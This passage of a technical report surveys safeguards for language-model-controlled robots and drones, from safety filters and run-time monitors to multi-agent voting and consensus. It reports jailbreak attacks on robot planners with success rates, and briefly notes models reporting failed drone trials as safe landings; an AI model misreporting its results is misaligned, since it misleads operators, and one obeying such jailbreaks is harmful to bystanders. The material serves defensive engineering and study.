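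u = u_model if the predicted next state is in the safe set, and u = u_backup otherwise.

The safe set must contain only states from which the backup can keep the machine safe. A drone 2 metres from a wall could be in the safe set at 1 metre per second but outside it at 10 metres per second, because it could not stop in time at that speed.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, turns this idea into an industry standard for run-time assurance. In the corridor drone, one cycle could work like this:

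1. The complex function, here the language model, requests 2 metres per second forwards.
2. The input manager supplies the drone's position and speed.
3. The safety monitor checks whether the drone could still stop before the fire door if it obeyed.
4. If it could, the switch passes the command to the autopilot.
5. If it could not, the switch hands control to the recovery function, which brakes and hovers.

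ASTM presents this as an alternative to verifying the complex function during design. It covers purchased software whose source code is unavailable, and it should let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with fewer new approvals. Both features suit language models, which engineers often rent from a provider that replaces them every few months. Engineers still have to verify the other components to the level a safety assessment requires.

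Aircraft already use similar designs. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler one based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the simpler one can handle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an automatic system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground by performing a fixed roll-and-pull-up manoeuvre.

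A Simplex system can give the complex controller only as much freedom as the certified safe set allows, as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) points out. If engineers can prove recovery only at low speeds, the switch will keep interrupting a model that flies faster, even when nothing is wrong.

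### A safety filter for a wall

A safety filter can adjust a command just enough to make it safe, instead of switching to a backup. Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a wall. If d is its distance from the wall and v its speed towards it, the remaining margin is d − 1, and it shrinks at speed v. The filter limits the speed in proportion to the margin:

v ≤ k(d − 1).

The constant k determines how late and how hard the robot slows down. With k = 1 per second and d = 3 metres, the limit is 2 metres per second. The filter would then reduce a command from the model of 4 metres per second to 2, but leave a command of 1.5 unchanged. The limit falls to 1 metre per second at 2 metres and to zero at 1 metre.

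In the worst case, the model always requests more than the limit, so the robot always moves at the limit. Its distance is then

d(t) = 1 + (d(0) − 1) e^(−kt).

Starting from 3 metres, the robot is 1.74 metres from the wall after one second, 1.27 after two and 1.10 after three. It keeps approaching the 1-metre line but never crosses it. The proof makes no assumption about the model, so it would hold even if the model requested speeds at random. In this example, d − 1 is what engineers call a control barrier function. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of threats and defences, lists such functions among the methods that guarantee a machine stays in a safe set.

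The proof assumes that the robot can slow down quickly enough to follow the limit. This requires a deceleration of kv, which is 2 metres per second squared at 2 metres per second. On a slippery floor where the robot can slow down at only 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs 4 metres to stop and hits the wall. With k = 0.5, the limit at 3 metres would be 1 metre per second, and the robot could follow it even on that floor. Engineers therefore have to choose k for the worst conditions they expect, which makes the robot slower in better conditions too.

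Several filters can also conflict with each other. A robot in a corridor 1.8 metres wide cannot stay at least 1 metre from both walls, so it needs a rule for which limit to relax. Jäger and colleagues mention another drawback, chattering, in which the command jumps rapidly back and forth.

A filter for a language model can be even simpler if the model moves the robot one step at a time. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes software that subtracts the length of each requested move from the distance a laser scanner measures ahead. The software rejects the move if less than a fixed clearance would remain in any direction within a certain angle. With an obstacle 1,000 millimetres away and a clearance of 300, it would allow a move of 700 millimetres but not 800.

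Zhang and colleagues combined this check with defences against prompt injection and reported improvements of 30.8% under attack and up to 325% in complex environments. These gains are relative, so they are little help in judging the remaining risk. For example, a rise from 10% to 42.5% is a 325% improvement.

### What a stable inner loop can absorb

In Du and Chan's argument that a stable inner loop can absorb a supervisor's errors, the model's setting is

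θ = θ* + δ,

where θ* is the ideal setting and δ the model's error. If the controller's command never changes by more than L times the change in the setting, the error in the command is at most L|δ|. A bounded error in the setting therefore causes a bounded disturbance, and control engineers know how to build loops that tolerate those.

Suppose a drone should fly 2 metres from a wall, and its inner loop moves it towards the set distance at a speed of k times the remaining gap. If the model sets 2.3 metres, the drone settles 0.3 metres too far out. In general, its position x satisfies

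|x(t) − θ*| ≤ |x(0) − θ*| e^(−kt) + max|δ|.

The first term is the drone's initial error, which dies away. The second is the model's largest error, which the loop doesn't amplify. But stability only ensures that the machine follows its settings smoothly. If the model's setting is 3 metres too low, the target lies behind the wall, and the inner loop will fly the drone into it.

The argument therefore depends on the size of δ. Du and Chan assume rather than derive a limit on the probability of large errors, and their assumption allows distributions in which very large errors are not especially rare. Even if only one setting in a thousand is dangerously wrong, a model that chooses a new setting every ten seconds will choose a dangerous one about every three hours.

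Engineers can enforce a limit by clamping the settings, so that ordinary code replaces any value outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it. If the drone accepts only distances between 1.5 and 3 metres from the wall and the ideal is 2, the error in the setting can't exceed 1 metre, whatever the model writes. This removes the weakest assumption, that the model's error stays within a limit, but every value in the range has to be safe whenever the model might choose it. If someone is standing 2.5 metres from the wall, a permitted setting can still steer the drone into them. A narrower range is safer but leaves the model less to decide.

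The setting also becomes outdated between calls. If the corridor narrows so that the ideal distance shifts by 0.1 metres per second, a model that answers every five seconds adds as much as 0.5 metres of error. Frequent switching between settings can destabilise a machine that is stable under each setting alone. Du and Chan's argument is only a template, so engineers have to check all of these conditions for each machine.

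### Rules that depend on the situation

A formula can keep a robot away from a wall, but a rule like "don't block an emergency exit" requires someone or something to recognise the exit. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which uses a second language model for this. Engineers give this model general rules, such as not to harm anyone, and a description of the robot. During operation, the model also receives the robot's map of nearby places and objects, and writes specific rules such as "never go to region 4". It never sees the user's instructions, so an attacker cannot influence it through them.

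Conventional software then checks the robot's plan against these rules step by step. If the plan breaks a rule, the software replaces it with a plan that complies.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested this with seven kinds of harmful order, including blocking an exit and colliding with a person. Some attacks used RoboPAIR, a program that searches for wordings that make a robot's model comply. Each attack consisted of 210 simulated trials, and GPT-4o (2024) served both as the planner and in RoboGuard. These are the shares of harmful orders that succeeded, in percent:

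| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Request inside a deceptive template | 82.3 | 0.9 |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3 | 2.3 |
| RoboPAIR with access to RoboGuard's internal state | not tested | 5.2 |

The robot still completed all the harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 RoboPAIR attacks succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it, although with 35 trials the true success rate against RoboGuard could plausibly be as high as 10%.

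These are large improvements, but a persistent attacker could still succeed. At a 5.2% success rate, someone who tried ten different harmful orders would have about a 41% chance of at least one working, if the attempts were independent.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always produces a plan that obeys the rules it receives. The failures therefore came from the rules that the language model wrote. In some scenarios, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning before it wrote the rules, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. Shortening the reasoning to save time would probably make the guardrail less safe.

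Using the same model twice also creates a risk of common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they share a weakness. If GPT-4o misses a hazard when it plans, it may well miss it too when it writes the rules. Using a different model in the guardrail could reduce this risk.

### From a sentence to a formal specification

Engineers can also use the language model only to translate the instruction, and have conventional software compute the whole controller. *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. GPT-4o turned each task description into a formal specification of the start, target and obstacles. The control software divided the vehicle's possible positions and orientations into small cells, then worked out which commands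 would take the vehicle through them to the target without hitting an obstacle. In one version, a second copy of GPT-4o compared the specification with the description and sent back any errors.

The test contained 20 problems, each in three wordings:

| Method | Correct results, of 60 | Problems solved in at least one wording, of 20 | Problems solved in all three, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model plans the route itself | 7 | 4 | 0 |
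| Model writes the specification | 34 | 14 | 9 |
| Second model checks it | 39 | 16 | 10 |

Bayat and colleagues report that success rose from 20% to 80%, counting a problem as solved if at least one wording of it succeeded. An operator gives an instruction only once, so the 39 correct results out of 60, or 65%, are a better guide. The checking model also blocked most of the wrong specifications, which may matter more for safety than the extra successes. But with more rounds of correction, the first model sometimes produced wrong specifications that looked valid enough to pass, so the researchers limited correction to two rounds.

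Richer instructions need a richer language. Linear temporal logic expresses requirements about order and time, using F for "at some point" and G for "always". "Visit the store room, then the charging dock, and never enter the laboratory" becomes

F(store ∧ F dock) ∧ G ¬laboratory,

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". If a model writes F store ∧ F dock instead, the robot may visit the two places in either order. The control software would then produce a controller that provably does the wrong thing.

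*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 5,900 such translations. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 69.0% correct when the prompt included examples. It got 48.4% right on instructions for a simulated robot. Translation was much less reliable than the control software, which found a controller for 97.3% of the correct translations it supported. Every one of those controllers met its specification.

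Many of the test formulas were randomly generated and more convoluted than anything an operator would request. Accuracy fell as formulas became more complex, so models should do better on short instructions. On the other hand, the researchers checked test sentences for mistakes only when every model had failed on them, and the corrections raised the average score by about ten percentage points.

Before the software computes a controller, it uses fixed rules to translate the formula back into English and has the user confirm the translation. This could catch many of the errors, but the researchers have not yet measured how often users notice a mistake.

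### Noticing that something is unusual

Filters and specifications cover hazards that a person or system has described. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) built a drone monitor that reacts to anything unfamiliar.

In the fast first stage, a small language model turns a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the description's meaning. The software compares this embedding with those from earlier, uneventful flights and raises an alarm if even the closest matches are not similar enough. On a Jetson computer, object detection and embedding together ran about 19 times a second.

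An alarm triggers the second stage, in which a large language model decides whether the drone should continue or go to one of several emergency landing sites. While the model decides, the flight controller allows only movements that keep those sites within reach, which usually slows the drone. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen site if the model answers within a set time and the drone had a feasible recovery plan to begin with.

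In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the site the model chose. With a planner that kept recovery plans ready but ignored the model's delay, it reached the site in 23% of cases. With one that looked for a route only after detecting danger, it did so in 15%.

The simulation allowed the large model 1.5 seconds to respond. When Sinha and colleagues timed GPT-4 with reasoning on their hardware, it took 18.9 seconds on average. At its average speed of about 2.5 metres per second, the drone would fly about 47 metres in that time, compared with 4 metres in the time allowed. A structured decision model from 2026 would usually answer within 1.5 seconds but would occasionally exceed the limit. An engineer could solve this by having the drone go to a preselected site if no answer arrives in time.

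The 100% also measures only whether the drone could still reach the site, not whether the model chose well. In a separate test with text descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, GPT-4 called for an emergency response to 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

False alarms could be a bigger problem in everyday use. The threshold Sinha and colleagues used in their text tests flags about 5% of ordinary observations. At ten observations a second, that would be one false alarm every two seconds on average, though the alarms would cluster because consecutive images are similar. A version that worked directly on camera images in a driving simulator flagged 57% of ordinary scenes when its records didn't include the route.

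### What safeguards miss

A safety filter limits how a machine moves, not which destination it is heading for, so it can let a model pursue a wrong goal inside the permitted region. When Gemini 2.5 Flash sent a person in a burning building to fetch documents, every step of the route could have kept a safe distance from the walls, and a filter would not have intervened. Engineers can restrict the model to approved destinations, but in an emergency the documents' location might be on that list too.

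A filter that works as designed can still let the robot crash if its sensor data is wrong. Suppose the sensor overestimates the distance to a wall by 1.5 metres, perhaps because the wall is made of glass. When the robot reaches the wall, the sensor still shows 1.5 metres, so the filter permits a speed of 0.5 metres per second and the robot crashes. If the model and the filter use the same camera, one error can affect both, so the filter should have its own sensor. RoboGuard has the same weakness, because it can't write a rule to protect a person who isn't on the robot's map.

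A safety filter can miss hazards that nobody specified. *Context-Aware LLM-Based Safe Control Against Latent Risks* (Luu, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of children hidden behind a school bus. A filter that keeps a car away from visible pedestrians does nothing until a child appears. In the paper's system, a language model infers from the bus that children may be nearby and adds limits on speed and distance, and a conventional controller then applies them.

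A promising way to use a model's general knowledge is to let it tighten the verified limits but never loosen them. A mistaken inference will then usually slow the system down rather than make it unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues treat "stop" as inherently safe, which is reasonable for a small robot in a room but not for a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in the air. When stopping is unsafe, the recovery function has to be a manoeuvre, such as climbing or moving a car to the hard shoulder of a motorway, and the monitor must act while that manoeuvre is still possible. If a drone over water no longer has enough battery to reach land, no recovery function can help, because the monitor would have had to turn it round minutes earlier.

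### Can a person step in?

ASTM allows a person to act as the recovery function. That person then has to meet the same deadline as software would.

The best measurements of how quickly people take over from automation come from driving. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when holding a phone or looking at something else. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when they were under no time pressure.

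At 30 metres per second, a car travels 81 metres in 2.7 seconds. In the earlier braking example, with an obstacle 100 metres ahead, the driver could delay by at most 1.2 seconds, so most drivers would be too late. An operator watching several drones over a video link would presumably need longer, because they would first have to work out which drone is in trouble.

These times also apply only if the person realises they need to take over. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes. The car then failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Twenty-one drivers (28%) crashed even though they were looking at the obstacle. The researchers had told them about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road. The drivers apparently expected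 the car to avoid the obstacle, so more attention alone would not have helped.

People can trust a machine even after they have seen it fail. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which a robot guided 26 people to a meeting room, where a smoke alarm then went off. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in, although half of them had just watched it navigate badly. The simulated emergency may have seemed less serious than a real one, but the result is still a reason not to rely on bystanders to overrule a robot.

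A language model can also describe its own failure as a success, as models did in half of DroneServer's failed trials. An operator who reads "The drone has landed safely" has no reason to look at the altitude. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and that longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. The study used quiz questions, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on operators of real machines. The effect could be smaller for trained operators, but they would also have less time to check.

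The operator needs a status display that bypasses the model and an alarm that comes from the safety monitor. If the recovery function first brings the machine to a state it can hold, such as a hover with plenty of battery left, the operator has minutes instead of seconds to find out what happened.

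## What changes when many models must coordinate?

Safeguards such as a speed limit or a geofence protect one machine at a time. When several models control machines that share a space or a task, engineers must also consider how the models' errors combine. Researchers call each of these models an agent, because it has its own inputs and actions.

### More agents, more errors

If each of n agents makes a wrong decision with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong decision in a round is

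1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each agent gets 1% of its decisions wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one errs when each makes a single decision is 18% for 20 agents and 63% for 100. If 20 agents each decide every ten seconds, they make about 72 wrong decisions an hour, compared with three or four for a single agent.

Coordination matters more when the machines' tasks are closely connected. If twenty robots each search their own room, an error by one usually spoils only that robot's search, but if they all cross the same junction, one error can block or damage several of them.

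If the agents tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, fewer rounds contain an error, but more agents err in the rounds that do. In the extreme case, all 20 agents err together in 1% of rounds, and no agent is left to notice the mistake.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that controllers can cause an accident through their interaction even when each works as designed, so engineers cannot just check each component separately. For example, twenty cars that learn of the same traffic jam may all take the same side street and create a new jam there, even though the detour would have been right for any one of them alone. Two robots may each receive a permitted command to move to the same free spot. A safety filter that checks each robot only against the walls would allow both moves, so the software must also compare the robots' planned paths with each other. Twenty robots form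 190 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, which an ordinary computer can check quickly if it receives all the positions in time.

### What a vote can and cannot fix

Extra agents can also make a system more reliable. Suppose three agents assess the same situation, each chooses "stop" or "continue", and ordinary software takes the majority. The vote goes wrong only if at least two agents err, which has a probability of

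3p²(1 − p) + p³.

With independent errors of 1%, that is about 0.03%, more than thirty times better than one agent.

The vote fails much more often if some errors have a common cause. If a tenth of each agent's errors come from a weakness that all three share, they err together in 0.1% of decisions, and each errs separately in another 0.9%. The vote then fails in about 0.12% of decisions, four times as often as with independent errors. Adding agents hardly helps in this case. Five agents would reduce the failure rate to 0.001% if their errors were independent, but only to 0.10% with the shared weakness.

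A tenth is probably optimistic for copies of one model. The copies have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so the same input gives them almost the same probabilities. In the hard evacuation test, a majority of three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash would choose the exit about 75% of the time, up from 67% for one copy. However, a vote cannot correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

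### Do different models make different mistakes?

Models from different developers make overlapping errors too, which limits the benefit of combining them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would presumably also agree more often than chance. The overlap was larger for models from the same developer. It was also larger for more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs, so it may well grow as models improve.

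Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted this overlap into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged, for instance, whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

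The average correlation on the main dataset was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more such models could not raise that figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Its best member reached 71.8% alone, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People often disagree about such sentences, so the models' errors could overlap less on questions with clear answers.

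Different models can fail on the same questions, even in mathematics. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. Voting, or any other method that picks one of the models' answers, could therefore score at most 94.8%. Software compared the answers with the official solutions, so some of the 17 problems may have been answered correctly in a form that the software did not recognise.

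Engineers can't use the correlations between pairs of models to work out how often all the models fail together. For example, if three models each err half the time and no two models' errors are correlated, all three could err together in a quarter of cases, or never. In Chen's data, a statistical model fitted to the pairs predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the actual rate. Engineers have to give every model the same test and count how often they all fail.

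The same problem limits how well one model can check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. They tested 15 open models and, in one version, read each model's judgement from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet mixing families hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim, which was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. The models' individual error rates were high and mattered about as much as the correlation.

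Mixing model families should help more when errors are rare, because nearly all joint errors then come from the correlation between models. Suppose each model is wrong 1% of the time, and the correlations of 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families still hold for models this accurate. Two models would then both be wrong in 0.37% of cases if they came from the same family and in 0.27% if they came from different ones. A checker from another family would therefore still miss about 27% of the first model's errors, while an independent checker would miss 1%.

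Engineers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking each model a question and its opposite. If two models both answer yes when asked whether the left path is shorter and yes when asked whether it is longer, both have made an error. Gorbett and colleagues found that this method revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It cannot reveal an error when both models get both questions wrong, because their answers are then consistent.

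A check that works on a different principle, such as a laser scanner, is likely to share fewer errors with the models because it does not depend on their training text.

### When one agent's error reaches the others

Agents that exchange messages can spread an error that would otherwise affect only one machine. Suppose a robot wrongly reports that a corridor is clear. A second robot plans its route through it, and a third repeats the report. A fourth receives three messages that the corridor is clear, which look like independent confirmation but all come from one observation. Software can recognise this only if each message records which sensor made the observation and when.

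*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two real cases from teams of LLM agents that made forecasts. In one, the later stages of a chain of models produced a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any substantial evidence. In the other, the agents disagreed, and criticism from some of them led the team to abandon the correct view.

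More capable models may not be better at correcting each other's errors. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached near-total consensus and corrected hardly any errors, while small models stayed more independent. The paper attributes this to stronger models giving more persuasive reasons, which makes the others more likely to defer.

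*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in 1,642 records from seven frameworks for teams of models. About 44% of the failures came from the design of the system, such as unclear tasks or roles. About 32% came from poor coordination between agents, and 23.5% from missing or inadequate checks on the result. The frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. The shares are approximate because a language model assigned the labels. The tasks were mostly programming and similar computer work.

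Many of these failures are therefore within engineers' control. For example, adding a verification step improved task success by 15.6%. Engineers may also be able to detect a failing conversation early from its messages, which is one aim of *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). But that study examined only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it does not show how often the same warning signs would cause false alarms in successful runs.

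### Does the structure of the team matter?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents work without contact, and software joins their results without comparing them. Decentralised agents discuss the task with each other in rounds. In a centralised team, a coordinator distributes the work and checks the results, and a hybrid team adds some direct discussion between the workers. The researchers tested nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, on six kinds of computer task, and gave teams and single agents the same total budget for reasoning. These are the averages:

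| Structure | Tasks completed | Turns per task | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Independent teams failed on 63.0% of the tasks, 1.18 times the single-agent failure rate of 53.4%. Their amplification figure of about 17, in the last column, is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on records of the runs, rather than a ratio of failure rates. It is hard to interpret, because independent teams have the highest figure although the researchers counted no coordination failures in them.

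Factual errors provide clearer evidence that checking helps. Teams whose agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Centralised teams were especially good at retaining information, omitting something necessary in 8.3% of cases, compared with at least 15.8% for single agents. However, hybrid teams made more numerical errors than single agents because rounding errors spread between agents.

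The benefit of a team depended mostly on whether the task could be divided. In financial analysis, where agents can study company filings, news and operations separately, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a planning task from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and independent teams lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%. Searching a large area resembles the financial task, because each machine can search its own part. Guiding one vehicle through a narrow passage is closer to the planning task, so a team of models would probably do it poorly. However, none of the six tasks involved a physical machine.

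### When a central checker helps

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) analyses a coordinator that catches a fixed share d of the workers' errors. If the workers err independently and any uncaught error makes the whole task fail, the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n.

With 20 agents that each have an error rate of 1%, the chance of an uncaught error in a round is 18%. A checker that misses 27% of their errors, as in the example with two model families, lowers that chance to about 5%.

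To achieve this, the checker needs its own evidence. If it receives only the message "corridor clear", it can assess whether the message is plausible but not whether it is true. It must also rarely reject correct decisions. If it wrongly rejects 1% of them, about 18% of rounds with 20 agents will include an unnecessary interruption. Finally, it must keep up with the agents. A checker that takes half a second per decision and handles them one at a time needs ten seconds for 20 agents.

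A central checker can also become a common cause of failure, because every machine loses its protection if the radio link or the central computer fails. Each machine therefore still needs its own safety monitor.

A strong model that checks the others may not make up for weak models on the machines. When Kim, Gu and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in a web-search task, centralised teams did better with strong workers under a weak coordinator than with weak workers under a strong one. *Agentic AI Meets Edge Computing in Autonomous UAV Swarms* (Nguyen, Truong and Le, 2026) proposes an arrangement like the second, in which a large model on the ground checks the small models on drones.

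### Agreement takes time

If agents discuss a decision in rounds and everyone waits for all the answers, the slowest agent determines how long each round takes. The decision model Jev took more than 2.6 seconds for one in twenty of its responses in Mario. If 20 agents were equally fast and their delays were independent, the chance that at least one would take longer than 2.6 seconds in a given round would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Three rounds of 2.6 seconds take 7.8 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels 78 metres.

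The software could continue once 15 of the 20 machines have answered, but the other five may then act on an older plan. Agents also have more to read as the group grows. If each sends a message to every other, 20 agents exchange 380 messages per round and 100 exchange 9,900. Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted a formula to their results that predicts 157 turns per task for ten agents, about 22 times as many as a single agent needed. The prediction is a rough extrapolation from small teams, and agents can take some of those turns at the same time.

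The situation may change while the agents are still discussing what to do. For example, a person might step into a doorway while two robots decide which goes through first. Agents can also disagree without any of them being wrong, because one saw the doorway two seconds before another. Engineers can avoid much of this discussion by setting simple rules in advance, such as "the robot with the lower number goes first", and reserving discussion for decisions that can wait.

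### How many faulty agents can a group tolerate?

Computer scientists have studied agreement between unreliable machines since around 1980. In the hardest version, a faulty participant can do anything, including sending different messages to different recipients. They call such faults Byzantine. To guarantee agreement among the others despite f such participants, a group needs at least

3f + 1 members.

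A group of three cannot tolerate even one faulty member. Suppose C tells A to go left and B to go right. B then tells A that C said "right". A can't tell whether C sent contradictory messages or B is misreporting, so it doesn't know whom to follow. With a fourth member, the others can outvote the faulty one. In general, fewer than a third of the members can be faulty, so twenty agents can tolerate six faulty ones and a hundred can tolerate 33. Unforgeable signatures relax this limit, because A could then verify what C told B.

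*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) notes that exact agreement also takes at least f + 1 rounds of messages to tolerate f faulty agents. Tolerating six faulty agents therefore takes at least seven rounds, or at least seven seconds if each round takes one second.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable procedure exists, but language models may not find it in conversation. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could agree on one of the numbers they started with. The agents had no preference among the numbers and had up to 50 rounds to agree. With no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16. Most failed groups ran out of time rather than settling on a wrong number, but a missing decision could still be dangerous for machines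 that need one.

If no agent is faulty, a few lines of code would solve this task in one round, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest number. The experiment used two small Qwen3 models from 2025, and the larger one succeeded much more often (67.4%) than the smaller (15.8%), so models from 2026 might well do better. The larger model's success rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1% when the instructions mentioned that malicious agents might be present, although there were none.

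Anand and Pappas added ordinary code to help the models. Before an agent sees the others' proposals, the code removes the f highest and the f lowest. If five drones propose altitudes of 28, 30, 30, 31 and 90 metres and the code allows for one faulty drone, it leaves 30, 30 and 31. In the tests, 15 honest agents, all running a small Llama model from 2024, had to agree on a number while other agents tried to keep them apart. These are the shares of runs that ended in agreement, with ten runs per figure and the code set to allow for six faulty agents:

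| Faulty agents | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The faulty agents' proposals were easy to filter out because they were extreme, and the code removes the highest and lowest numbers. An attacker who proposes a plausible number could get past it. The method also requires proposals that software can put in order, such as speeds or altitudes, so it would not work for choosing which door to use.

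Agreement also doesn't prove that a decision is correct. The limit of 3f + 1 assumes that most agents work properly. If all 20 agents run the same model and misread the same sign, they are all faulty at once and may agree on the wrong action.

### Biases that appear only in groups

Testing agents one at a time can miss a bias that develops when they interact. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. The software repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its last five games and did not know that it belonged to a group.

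Groups of agents settled on a single letter without anyone directing them. This happened with all four models tested, which date from 2024 or earlier, and in groups of up to 200 agents. Some letters won far more often than others, although each should have won about equally often if the agents had no preferences. The imbalance appeared even with models that showed no measurable preference in their first game.

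The bias came from how the agents reacted to their experience. In one example, an agent had twice failed to match its partner, first choosing M when its partner chose Q, then Q when its partner chose M. It chose M next in 84.8% of cases. With the two letters swapped throughout, an unbiased agent would have chosen Q just as often, but this one did so in only 45.1% of cases. Differences like this added up over many games until the whole group used the favoured letter.

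The same process could help machines coordinate, for instance if a fleet of robots settled on passing each other on the right. But testing one robot would not predict which side the fleet would choose, and that side could be a bad choice for the building. The choice might also change later. When Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter, the whole group switched once there were enough of them, and it took fewer agents to overturn the less favoured convention. A few faulty or hijacked robots might change a fleet's convention in the same way, so engineers should write any convention that affects safety into the code rather than leave the models to develop it.

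## How do language models perform in drone swarms?

A drone swarm is a group of drones that share a task and fly without a pilot for each one. Engineers have connected language models to swarms in three ways. One model can turn an instruction into a plan for all the drones, which ordinary software then carries out. One model can keep supervising during the flight and send new commands as reports come in. Or each drone can have its own model and exchange messages with the others. The weak points differ:

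| | One plan for all drones | One supervisor in flight | A model on each drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Delays take-off and every change of plan | Delays every correction, for the whole swarm | Each drone waits only for its own model, which runs on a small computer |
| Text the model must take in | Grows with the number of drones | Grows with the number of drones and the length of the flight | Grows with the length of the flight and the messages from other drones |
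| Single point of failure | The plan itself | The model and its radio link | No central computer, but identical models share weaknesses |

Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators. The main exceptions are drone shows, a few flights in which one model directed others, and an outdoor team of one drone and a ground robot.

### One plan for all the drones

*SkySim* (Shibu, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.5 Pro to arrange 3, 10 or 30 simulated drones into shapes. The model receives the drones' positions and an instruction such as "Form a circle", and returns one target position per drone. Software rejects malformed lists and targets outside a fixed volume, and the drones then hold their positions. The model got every tested shape right, including a grid, a sphere and a Christmas tree.

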